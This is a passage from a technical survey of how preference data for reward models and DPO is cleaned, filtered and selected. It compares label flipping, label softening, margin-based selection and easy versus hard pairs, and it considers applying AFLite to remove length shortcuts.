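Wang and colleagues next split the training data into ten equal groups by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The remaining groups produced useful models, although the group with the largest margins didn't produce the best one. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and trained on those groups again, accuracy improved considerably.

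This result could arise whether the labels in the lowest groups were wrong or right. Suppose the ten models had all learned to prefer longer responses. The pairs with the lowest margins would then be those where people chose the shorter response. A model trained only on those pairs would learn to prefer shorter responses and do worse than guessing on validation data where the longer one usually wins. Flipping the labels would raise its accuracy by teaching it the shortcut of preferring longer responses.

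That possibility is realistic, because in Singhal and colleagues' data maps, the chosen response was nearly always the shorter one in pairs that the reward model got confidently wrong. GPT-4's labels are a partial check, because GPT-4 didn't learn from these pairs, but judges like it may also favor longer responses. To rule the problem out, someone would have to compare response lengths in the lowest groups or have people relabel those pairs.

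Softening a label means telling the model that the recorded choice is only probably right. With p as the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, the loss becomes:

loss = −[(1 − α) × log p + α × log(1 − p)]

With softened labels, the loss is lowest at p = 1 − α. If α is 0.1, the best probability is 0.9, a margin of about 2.2, and the loss rises if the margin grows further. In ordinary training, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. On the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, ordinary training quickly reduced the loss on the training pairs almost to zero while the loss on validation pairs rose. Softening the labels prevented this and clearly improved accuracy. Softening can therefore help even where nearly all the labels are right, by keeping the model from becoming too sure of a simple pattern.

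Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the whole dataset after flipping or softening the labels of pairs with negative mean margins. Ordinary training reached a higher peak than these methods on the original validation labels before it declined. Flipping and softening were more stable and did better overall once the researchers also tested on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where both sets of labels agreed. If the validation set has the same errors as the training set, a model scores higher by learning them, so the score can't show whether cleaning worked.

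GPT-4 judged the policies trained with PPO on the cleaned reward models to be clearly better on harmful prompts but only slightly better on ordinary requests for help. GPT-4 also supplied some of the validation labels, so human judges would have made a stronger test.

### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly even when many of its training labels are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped random labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped.

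The results are less reassuring for some datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy, while those trained on HH-RLHF kept 79% to 93%. These percentages look high partly because guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. A model that kept 79% would be about 55% accurate, leaving about a quarter of its original advantage over guessing.

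The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the ranking survives. Suppose the recorded choice would win with probability q if there were no errors, and someone flips a random share f of the labels. The probability that best fits the flipped data is:

q′ = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f

For q = 0.9 and f = 0.3, q′ is 0.66. The model should still rank the pair correctly, but the best margin falls from 2.2 to 0.66. As long as f is below one half, q′ stays on the same side of 0.5 as q, and with enough data, accuracy wouldn't change. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in their reward models, whose probabilities moved toward 0.5 as the share of flipped labels grew.

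Label errors can therefore shrink the margin substantially while barely lowering accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF. The average margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and 33% for one with 2 billion. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. For a pair with q = 0.9, the formula predicts that the margin halves at about 19%, which is between those two results.

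In one test, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing which pairs to flip by their margins. Flipping the pairs with the lowest margins almost destroyed the reward signal, while flipping those with the highest left it largely intact. This is a little surprising, since a flipped easy pair should strongly contradict what the model has learned. If this holds for other datasets, errors among hard pairs do the most harm, and those errors remain after a filter removes the easy pairs.

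Wu also found that the correlation between reward and response length grew from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were flipped. Labels flipped at that rate carry no information, so the model can't have learned from them to reward longer responses. It apparently relied on length, a simple feature, because the labels provided nothing better to learn. Deleting easy pairs to remove a shortcut could therefore strengthen one if the remaining labels are noisy enough.

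### Keeping and flipping pairs at scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the cleaning of 40 million preference pairs collected from public datasets. In the first stage, people checked a small part of the data using search engines and other tools. Language models labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. This stage produced about a million pairs.

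The second stage used no new human labels. It used two reward models, one trained only on the human-checked pairs and the other, the best from the first stage, trained mainly on the language models' labels. Liu and colleagues kept a pair with its label if the model trained on human-checked pairs agreed with the label and either the other reward model or the language models did too. This rule keeps pairs that models predict correctly, whereas AFLite deletes them. Liu and colleagues also tried flipping the labels of the discarded pairs and training on them.

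To test the decisions, people judged random samples of kept and flipped pairs. The table shows how often they agreed with the resulting label. The older models are previous Skywork reward models.

| Models that made the decision | Kept pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
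| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-checked pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

Using two models adds little by itself. The two older models together did slightly worse than the better of them alone, while the model trained on human-checked pairs came close to the best result on its own. The source of the labels mattered more than the number of models voting. People still disagreed with one in seven of the kept labels.

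Flipping labels also improved the reward models, but only slightly when people's judgments had not guided the decisions about which labels were wrong. In an earlier version of the data, after eight rounds of the first stage, the average benchmark score was 72.2 with the original pairs, 79.0 with the filtered ones and 83.0 when training also included the discarded pairs with their labels flipped. Without human guidance, filtering reached 74.2 and adding the flipped pairs raised this only to 74.5.

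These results may not carry over to other datasets. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods for cleaning preference data and finds that their effectiveness varies with the dataset and the model. It notes that nobody has true labels to check the methods against, so it judges each method by the language models trained on the cleaned data.

### When people really disagree

Flipping a label assumes that the rejected response was the better one, but sometimes people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the reasons for disagreement in human-labeled preference data into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as an underspecified task or the style of the response, rather than simple error. If someone asks for a poem without giving a length, one labeler may prefer four lines and another forty.

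Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs of this kind, each labeled by one person, and 60% of people prefer the short poem. About 60 labels will favor the short poem and 40 the long one. A reward model that fits them well gives the short poem a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which reflects a mild preference. Removing the labels that contradict a reward model's ranking deletes the 40 minority labels, and flipping them makes all 100 labels favor the short poem. Either way, the new reward model is trained on unanimous labels, which push the margin up without limit.

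Deleting easy pairs distorts the same data in the other direction. The 60 majority labels are the predictable ones, so a filter that removed them all in one pass would leave only the 40 minority labels and teach the model that people prefer long poems. AFLite rescores the data repeatedly, so it would be more likely to stop once the two sides were balanced, but the balanced data would still show no overall preference.

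Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that not every discarded pair is wrong or useless, and that having labelers follow written guidelines for each pair made the labels more consistent but may have left out minority preferences. The 92% agreement on flipped pairs doesn't show that the original labelers made mistakes, because it measures only whether the people who checked the pairs preferred the new label.

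If several people label each pair, developers can keep the disagreement instead of resolving it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a group of eight reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of people who preferred it. Developers can also train one model on the split itself, with a label such as 60/40.

Pavlovic and colleagues compared such split labels with corrected ones, using small image classifiers and an average of six labels per image. Their hardest dataset consists of computer-generated digits designed to be ambiguous. On images where all labelers agreed, replacing the original labels with the labelers' choice raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points. Where they disagreed, it raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, and using the split labels added another 4 to 6. Correcting labels in this case helped mainly where there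 was a clear right answer, but language models and preference pairs could behave differently.

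## Whether easy or hard preference pairs train better models

Several studies find that reward models and language models learn more from easy preference pairs, while others find that hard pairs work better. The studies measure difficulty in at least five ways, so a pair that counts as easy in one study can be among the hardest in another.

### Five measures of difficulty

One measure is the margin from an outside reward model. Another is DPO's implicit margin, which compares a policy π trained with DPO to the reference model π_ref that it started from. For a prompt x with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l:

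implicit margin = β × [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]

The constant β controls how close DPO keeps the policy to the reference model. The margin is positive if training multiplied the chosen response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected response's.

A judge's rating gap is the difference between the grades that a language model such as GPT-4 gives the two responses in a pair. Computing it doesn't require a reward model. A fourth measure is the training loss on a pair, which falls as the margin rises. A fifth is the order in which a model learns the pairs, recorded as the training step after which each pair's margin stays above some level.

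In an invented example, a user asks for the year of the first Moon landing and nothing else. The chosen response is "1969", and the rejected one gives the year inside a paragraph about the Apollo programme. A judge gives the chosen response 4.5 out of 5 and the rejected one 3.0, because only the first follows the instruction. A reward model with a length bias gives the chosen response 1.0 and the rejected one 3.0. DPO training, with β set to 0.1, has raised the log probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 10.

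| Measure | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating gap | 1.5 | easy |
| Reward model's margin | −2.0 | hard |
| Reward model's margin, ignoring the sign | 2.0 | easy |
| DPO implicit margin | −0.8 | hard |
| DPO loss | 1.17 (a margin of 0 gives 0.69) | hard |
| Step at which the implicit margin stays above 0.4 | not reached | hard |

Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that, in real data, margins from reward models and implicit margins often conflict on the same pairs.

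### Large margins and the error in a single label

A single recorded choice doesn't show how divided opinion is. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, base an argument for large margins on this. They compare the loss used in training with the loss that would apply if the share p of people who prefer the chosen response were known. For a pair with margin m, the two differ by (1 − p) × m. Lin and colleagues give the mean squared difference over a dataset as:

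error = [variance of p + (1 − mean of p)²] × mean of m²

The first factor is small when p is high on average and similar across pairs, so the paper recommends pairs with large and consistent margins. Collecting more labels would also reduce the error, but it is expensive. Estimating p to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 labels for a pair on which opinion is evenly split.

The second factor weakens this argument because it grows with the margin. In the formula, p and m also vary independently, although Lin and colleagues calculate p from m. With p taken from the Bradley-Terry formula, (1 − p) × m is 0 at a margin of 0, peaks at about 0.28 near a margin of 1.3, and falls to 0.03 at a margin of 5. The error is therefore small when the margin is either near zero or large, which is a reason to prefer large margins to medium ones but not to delete pairs near zero.

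The experiments are better evidence. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the absolute value of its margin, and trained new reward models on subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90%. They used each new reward model to train a policy with PPO, and GPT-4 compared 512 of the policy's responses with the chosen responses in the test set. The table gives each policy's win rate, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

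| Base model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Each subset figure is the best among several subset sizes, which inflates both subset columns, but the large-margin subsets still lead the random ones by 6 to 9 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. With DPO in place of PPO, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model won 73.6% of comparisons after training on the 60% of pairs with the largest implicit margins, compared with 66.8% after training on all pairs.

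Cleaner labels could explain much of this. In one sample, GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest margins, but on fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on large-margin subsets ranked test pairs about as well as those trained on random subsets. The large-margin models gave more confident scores, which may have made them more useful for PPO.

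*Less is More* (2025) also recommends large margins, in this case for DPO. It combines margins from outside reward models with implicit ones, so that errors in any single source matter less.

### Pairs beyond a model's capacity

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty with the same kind of model they meant to train. They split the preference data in half at random, trained a copy of the model on each half with DPO, and calculated each copy's loss on the half it hadn't seen. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair.

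This average approximates the order in which models learn the pairs, and takes less compute to obtain. Gao and colleagues recorded that order for 300 test pairs in 40 training runs with four models, and found it very consistent. Its correlation with the average loss was above 0.92 for every model. Difficulty measured this way is a stable property of a pair, at least among models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

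Gao and colleagues then trained four models on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller collection of 7,000 pairs. In every case, adding the hardest pairs made the model worse. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest part of the data and presents it from easy to hard, though the order made little difference. The table shows results for training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and the length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts.

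| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, all pairs | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Larger models could learn from more of the hard pairs. With Qwen 2.5 on the smaller dataset, the share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter version to 81% for the 14-billion one. Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs hurt a model when they exceed its capacity.

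They also tested whether the hard pairs were mislabeled. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't prevent the decline, so they infer that wrong labels aren't the main cause. But this test can't rule out mislabeling as the main cause, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong.

### Low-loss pairs and an oracle

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) sorts pairs more like a data map does, by each pair's loss and accuracy across the epochs of reward-model training. It calls pairs with a low mean loss robust, those with high loss and low accuracy non-robust, and those with highly variable loss and near-random predictions ambiguous. These groups roughly match the easy-to-learn, hard-to-learn and ambiguous regions of a data map.

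Researchers trained reward models on 50% subsets of each kind of preference pair and on all the data, then used each reward model to train a policy. GPT-4 judged whether each policy's responses won, lost or tied against the reference responses from supervised fine-tuning.

| Reward model trained on | Helpfulness, won / lost | Harmlessness, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
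| All pairs | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Non-robust pairs | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous pairs | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

This is almost the reverse of Swayamdipta and colleagues' result on WinoGrande, where training on the ambiguous third of the data worked best and training on the high-confidence third worked worst. The two datasets may be ambiguous in different ways. A WinoGrande question has a right answer that RoBERTa takes time to learn, whereas Zhang, Jing and colleagues found that people also struggle to tell apart the two responses in many ambiguous preference pairs.

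A reward model that chooses its own training pairs by low loss may keep the ones that fit its mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues therefore train two reward models together. Each selects the lowest-loss 70% or 80% of every batch to train the other, and both train on the data in order from easy to hard. Training on HH-RLHF this way raised accuracy from 66.5% to 77.6% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. With 40% of the training labels flipped, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 74.4%, compared with 67.6% for a single model that chose its own pairs.

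In all these experiments, easy pairs are also more likely to have the right label. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to separate easiness from label accuracy by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. They compared easy and hard pairs for training reward models, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to a prompt against one another. Easier pairs gave consistently better results in all three, especially with small base models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. If the oracle's scores also determine which response counts as chosen, none of these pairs is mislabeled, and the advantage of easy pairs must come from something other than more accurate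 labels.

### Keeping the hardest tenth

The main evidence for hard pairs comes from Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They argue that a model should learn more from pairs with small margins, because a pair's training updates get weaker as its margin grows.

By the same reasoning, pairs with negative margins should produce the strongest updates. In these pairs, the selecting model's ranking disagrees with the label, because either the model or the label is wrong. Qi and colleagues exclude negative margins from their argument by assuming the data is well labeled. But they select pairs by ranking them by signed margin and keeping the lowest 10%, so any pairs with strongly negative margins are chosen first.

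They calculated the margins with a version of Llama 3 already trained with DPO, then trained a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, as a reward model on the selected pairs. The table shows the reward model's overall RewardBench score for each of four source datasets. SHP contains human preferences, and the paper classes the other three as synthetic.

| Training data | SHP (385,000) | Skywork (77,000) | UltraFeedback (61,000) | RLHFlow (100,000) |
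|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70.1 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Random 10% | 68.8 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| 10% chosen by Selective DPO | 69.2 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 75.2 |
| 10% with the smallest implicit margins | 70.6 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 75.2 |

The hardest tenth beat a random tenth on every dataset, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but beat the full data only on SHP. On RLHFlow, a method that selects text by how poorly it compresses scored 76.1, higher than either. Qi and colleagues say their subsets beat training on the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but their RewardBench table shows this in 11 of 20 comparisons, counting category scores and totals.

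The comparison with Selective DPO isn't a fair test of easy pairs. Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback and found that their method did worse when they kept too little. Qi and colleagues kept a tenth. They also say the method chooses pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match Gao and colleagues' description. The 10% of pairs with the largest implicit margins would have been a better baseline, but the experiment doesn't include it.

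The totals also don't show how much the results differed between categories. A reward model trained on the hardest tenth of Skywork scored 77.9 on Chat-Hard, where the responses in each pair are difficult to tell apart, compared with 64.3 for a random tenth and 68.9 for all pairs. On reasoning, it scored 61.4, compared with 63.4 for the random tenth and 83.5 for all pairs. Training on hard pairs evidently helped the model distinguish similar chat responses, but it didn't make up for the missing reasoning data.

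Qi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the subsets with DPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on the hardest tenth scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than one trained on a random tenth, a difference of about ten prompts out of 805. For the Skywork data, the hardest tenth gave a score 2.4 points higher than the full dataset, but a random tenth gave one 1.5 points higher, so more than half of the gain came from training on less data, regardless of difficulty.

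Training on 15% of SHP gave the best RewardBench score, 71.1. The score was 70.6 with 10% and fell to 62.8 with 5%. Small ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande failed in a similar way, but more completely.

### Training hard pairs differently

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that hard pairs are bad for DPO but propose another use for them. They measure difficulty by the rating gap recorded in UltraFeedback. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and its AlpacaEval 2 results got steadily worse from the easiest set to the hardest.

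They attribute this to likelihood displacement. DPO trains a policy to widen the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. That difference can widen while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. When the two are nearly identical, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other as well.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it trains the model to write the chosen response without using the rejected one. Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easier pairs and then fine-tunes on the chosen responses from pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. These 7,387 pairs made up about 12% of UltraFeedback. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

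| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, gap below 0.5 | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1.0 | 25.5% | 6.5% | |
| MixDPO, gap below 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% | |

MixDPO was best on AlpacaEval 2 but worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard. It also stopped working when the threshold moved about half of the pairs from DPO to fine-tuning. Either many of those pairs had been useful for DPO, or so much fine-tuning at the end undid what the model had learned earlier.

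Fine-tuning on the hard pairs clearly improved the length-controlled score compared with discarding them after the same DPO stage, but left the raw win rate roughly unchanged. It seems to have helped mainly by making responses shorter. This is good evidence that the chosen responses in hard pairs are worth imitating, but it doesn't show that the comparisons are informative, because fine-tuning never uses the rejected response. Reward models need the comparison, so MixDPO offers no direct way to use hard pairs in training them.

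### A map of responses instead of training

*Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts data maps to preference data, but its Alignment Data Map doesn't use training dynamics. Each point is a prompt from UltraFeedback with four responses by different language models. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same prompt, converted all five texts to embeddings, and measured how similar each response was to GPT-4o's. They then plotted the mean and variance of the four similarities. A prompt with similarities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.89 would have a high mean and low variance, because all four responses were about equally close to GPT-4o's.

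They put the third of prompts with the highest variance in one group and sorted the rest into groups by their mean. They then trained two models on each group, using both DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Training data | Mistral 7B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Mistral 7B, SimPO | Llama 3 8B, SimPO |
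|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.6% | 47.8% | 31.1% | 46.1% |
| Random third | 46.3% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 31.7% |
| High mean, low variance | 48.5% | 45.2% | 36.3% | 49.4% |
| Low mean, low variance | 47.8% | 42.2% | 17.9% | 31.7% |
| High variance | 36.2% | 39.4% | 19.9% | 28.1% |

Averaged over DPO and SimPO, training on the high-mean, low-variance third of the data gave slightly better results than training on all of it, with 42.4% against 40.4% for Mistral and 47.3% against 46.9% for Llama. The improvement appeared only with SimPO. With DPO, the same third did slightly worse than the full data, and for Llama it did no better than a random third.

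By the models' own margins, the best third of the pairs was harder than the worst third. When SimPO training began, the models could barely separate the chosen and rejected responses in the best, high-mean third, but their margins grew as training went on. In the worst, high-variance third, the models were fairly accurate from the start and improved little. These results therefore don't count in favor of easy pairs, even though the map's best region is in the same corner as the easy-to-learn region of an ordinary data map.

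Quality may matter more here than difficulty, because prompts in the high-mean third tend to have four good responses. The judge is GPT-4o, so a model trained on responses that resemble GPT-4o's may also win partly because GPT-4o rates that style higher.

### Why another study favors high variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but they measure the variance of something else. For each prompt, they sample five responses from the model they will train. An outside reward model scores the responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into the probability p that each response beats each of the others. Preference variance is the average of (p − 0.5)² over all these comparisons, and can't exceed 0.25.

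If all the responses to a prompt have the same score, every p is 0.5 and the preference variance is 0. If two of four responses score 4 and the other two score 0, a response that scores 4 beats one that scores 0 with probability 0.98. Eight of the twelve ordered comparisons are between responses with different scores. Each of these contributes about 0.23 and the other four contribute 0, so the variance, which is the average over all twelve, is 0.155. Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt with low preference variance can't produce a large DPO update. The proof gives only an upper limit, so a prompt with high variance may still produce a small update.

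Training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, across two models and two datasets. In each pair, the chosen response was the prompt's highest-scoring one and the rejected response was its lowest-scoring one. Selecting by variance also beat selecting prompts by the largest difference between any two scores. A single terrible response can create a large difference, but high preference variance requires many decisive comparisons.

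Guo and colleagues also trained a model on UltraFeedback's original pairs for the top 10% of prompts. It scored 34.3% on the length-controlled test, compared with 32.5% when trained on all prompts. Guo and colleagues describe the preference labels as human, but Lee and colleagues note that they came from GPT-4. There is also no comparison with a random 10% of prompts, which matters because training on a random tenth of the data sometimes beat training on all of it in Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments.

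High preference variance means large differences in reward, so this study belongs with those that favor easy pairs. On Lee and colleagues' map, high variance means that some responses resemble GPT-4o's answer more than others do, but a response can differ from that answer in wording or detail and be just as good. The responses also came from different sources. Guo and colleagues' model wrote its own, so the bad ones were mistakes it actually makes. Lee and colleagues used responses from UltraFeedback, which came from a pool of 17 models, and the models in their experiment could already recognize many of the worse ones.

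### Possible explanations for the disagreement

Model capacity partly explains why the studies disagree. Gao and colleagues' larger models could use more of the hard pairs, and Wibisono and colleagues found that the advantage of easy pairs was greatest for small models. But Qi and colleagues' reward model had only 2 billion parameters and still did better when trained on hard pairs than on random ones.

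Wrong labels would also make hard pairs harmful. The hardest tenth had its largest lead over a random tenth on Skywork, which was carefully curated. But when Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment on HH-RLHF, which is much noisier, the hardest tenth still beat a random one, by 70.5 to 68.0 on RewardBench. Wibisono and colleagues got the opposite result using an oracle, so label noise can't be the whole explanation either.

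The amount of data kept should matter too, since Sorscher and colleagues' pruning theory favors easy examples when data is scarce and hard ones when it is plentiful. The decline on SHP at 5% fits that theory. But Pang and colleagues got the best results from easy pairs when they used 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues used about 6,000 from the same dataset and did better with hard pairs than with random ones. The amounts were nearly the same, so something else must explain the difference.

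Whether researchers train a reward model or a policy also makes little difference. Lin et al. and Wibisono et al. favor easy pairs for both, and Qi et al. favor hard pairs for both. Likelihood displacement is an exception. It affects only policies, because a reward model outputs a score for each response and has no response probabilities to lower.

A more promising explanation is that the two studies measured difficulty differently. Pang and colleagues used a judge's ratings, which indicate how clear the difference between two responses is, while Qi and colleagues used an implicit margin, which indicates how well a particular model has learned that difference. A pair can have a difference that is clear to the judge but that the model hasn't learned, and both methods might keep such a pair.

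Huang and colleagues build on this idea with a measure called alignment potential. It is the gap between a target margin, which an outside reward model gives the pair, and the policy's current implicit margin. If the outside margin is 3.0 and the implicit margin is 0.1, the policy has a lot to learn from the pair. It has little to learn if the implicit margin is already 2.8, or if both margins are 0.1. Huang and colleagues report that pairs chosen this way gave better results than pairs chosen by existing measures, across several models and training objectives.

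Extreme pairs of either kind may also be poor choices. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence, meaning how closely its training update matches the update that would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third. Training on the low-influence third raised the loss on test pairs, apparently because many of its pairs were noisy or ambiguous. Training on the high-influence third lowered the loss at first and then raised it, as the model fitted a few pairs too strongly. The loss fell steadily only with the middle third.

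Influence rose with the implicit margin, with a correlation of 0.67 for one model. If that holds more widely, noise tends to go with the smallest margins and overfitting with the largest. The two models in this analysis had only about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. The same pair could help one model and harm another, so one model's ranking may be a poor guide for training another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than with its own.

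### Shortcut reliance behind the averages

Most of these results are average accuracies and win rates, which can rise while a model relies more on a shortcut. For example, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Selective DPO, tends to favor longer responses. In their tests, Mistral's raw win rate was lower than its length-controlled win rate after ordinary DPO, but higher after training on the easiest half. In Pang and colleagues' tests of the same method, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4% while the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%, which suggests that the apparent improvement came entirely from length.

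Lin and colleagues also tested their reward models for other biases, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views. The scores varied considerably with the share of data kept. Overall, models trained on large-margin pairs showed somewhat less bias than those trained on random subsets, so the filter didn't seem to make these biases worse.

Qi and colleagues checked whether their method was just a way of choosing long responses. A reward model trained on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs scored 73.0 on RewardBench, compared with 75.9 for the hardest 10%, so length doesn't account for the whole benefit. The responses their method selected were about 7% longer than average. The check covers only which pairs the method selects, so a reward model trained on them could still prefer longer responses.

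The effect on length bias may depend on the exact filtering rule. In Singhal and colleagues' data maps, the preferred response was mostly the longer one in pairs the model confidently got right, and the shorter one in pairs it confidently got wrong. A rule that keeps pairs with a low loss would keep the first group and drop the second, removing the strongest evidence against the shortcut of preferring longer responses. Lin and colleagues' rule ignores the sign of the margin, so it would keep both groups.

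## Filtering and reweighting preference pairs that carry shortcuts

A margin can be large because one response is better or because it is longer, so choosing pairs by margin doesn't reliably remove shortcuts. AFLite was designed to remove them and could be applied to preference pairs. No one seems to have published a run of AFLite itself on reward-model training data, although one could exist under another name. The steps are easy to work out, and they show why it would be risky.

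### AFLite on preference pairs

AFLite needs one embedding per example, but a preference pair has two responses. The natural solution is to train a warm-up reward model on a small part of the data, use it to embed each response together with its prompt, and subtract one embedding from the other:

d = Φ(prompt, response A) − Φ(prompt, response B)

The label is A or B, whichever is the chosen response. The order has to be random, because if the chosen response were always A, a classifier could get every pair right by always answering "A". The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

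A linear classifier with weights w picks A when w · d is positive. This is the same as giving each response the score w · Φ and picking the higher one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common reward model design in almost the same way, as a language model that produces features and a simple network, such as a single linear layer, that turns them into a score. AFLite's classifiers would therefore be small reward models, and the algorithm would delete the pairs that reward models rank correctly.

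Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one for length and one for factual accuracy, and the classifiers have learned to weight them equally. Each difference in this made-up table is the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value.

| Chosen response | Length | Accuracy | Sum | AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats itself, but is just as accurate | 2 | 0 | 2 | deletes |
| Corrects a mistake, at the same length | 0 | 2 | 2 | deletes |
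| Is much shorter and more accurate | −2 | 1 | −1 | keeps |
| Is shorter and less accurate (a labeling error) | −1 | −1 | −2 | keeps |

AFLite would rightly keep the third pair, which contradicts the length shortcut. But it would also keep the labeling error and delete the second pair, which is the clearest example for teaching a reward model about accuracy. More rounds wouldn't fix this, because if a linear classifier can detect accuracy from the embedding, AFLite would tend to keep removing pairs until accuracy no longer predicts which response people chose.

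The same objection applied to SNLI, but RoBERTa could still learn the task from the pairs left after filtering. Preference data may contain less signal to begin with, since Singhal and colleagues' reward models improved little on most pairs even when trained on the full datasets.

One remedy is to embed the responses without the prompt, much as Brown and colleagues hid the videos from their classifier. AFLite would then delete only pairs whose winner is predictable without the prompt. This is safer, but the analogy with hypothesis-only baselines in NLI is imperfect. In NLI, the label shouldn't be predictable from the hypothesis alone, whereas a garbled response is worse than a clear one for almost any prompt, so a response-only classifier should do better than chance even with perfect data.

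### Measuring a feature before filtering on it

A more cautious approach is to measure how much a suspected shortcut reveals before deleting anything. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, do this with usable information, which is how much a feature helps a particular kind of model predict the label. They train one copy of a small language model, T5-base, with the feature as its input and another copy with no input. For one pair, the usable information in bits is:

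log₂(probability of the label, given the feature) − log₂(probability of the label, given nothing)

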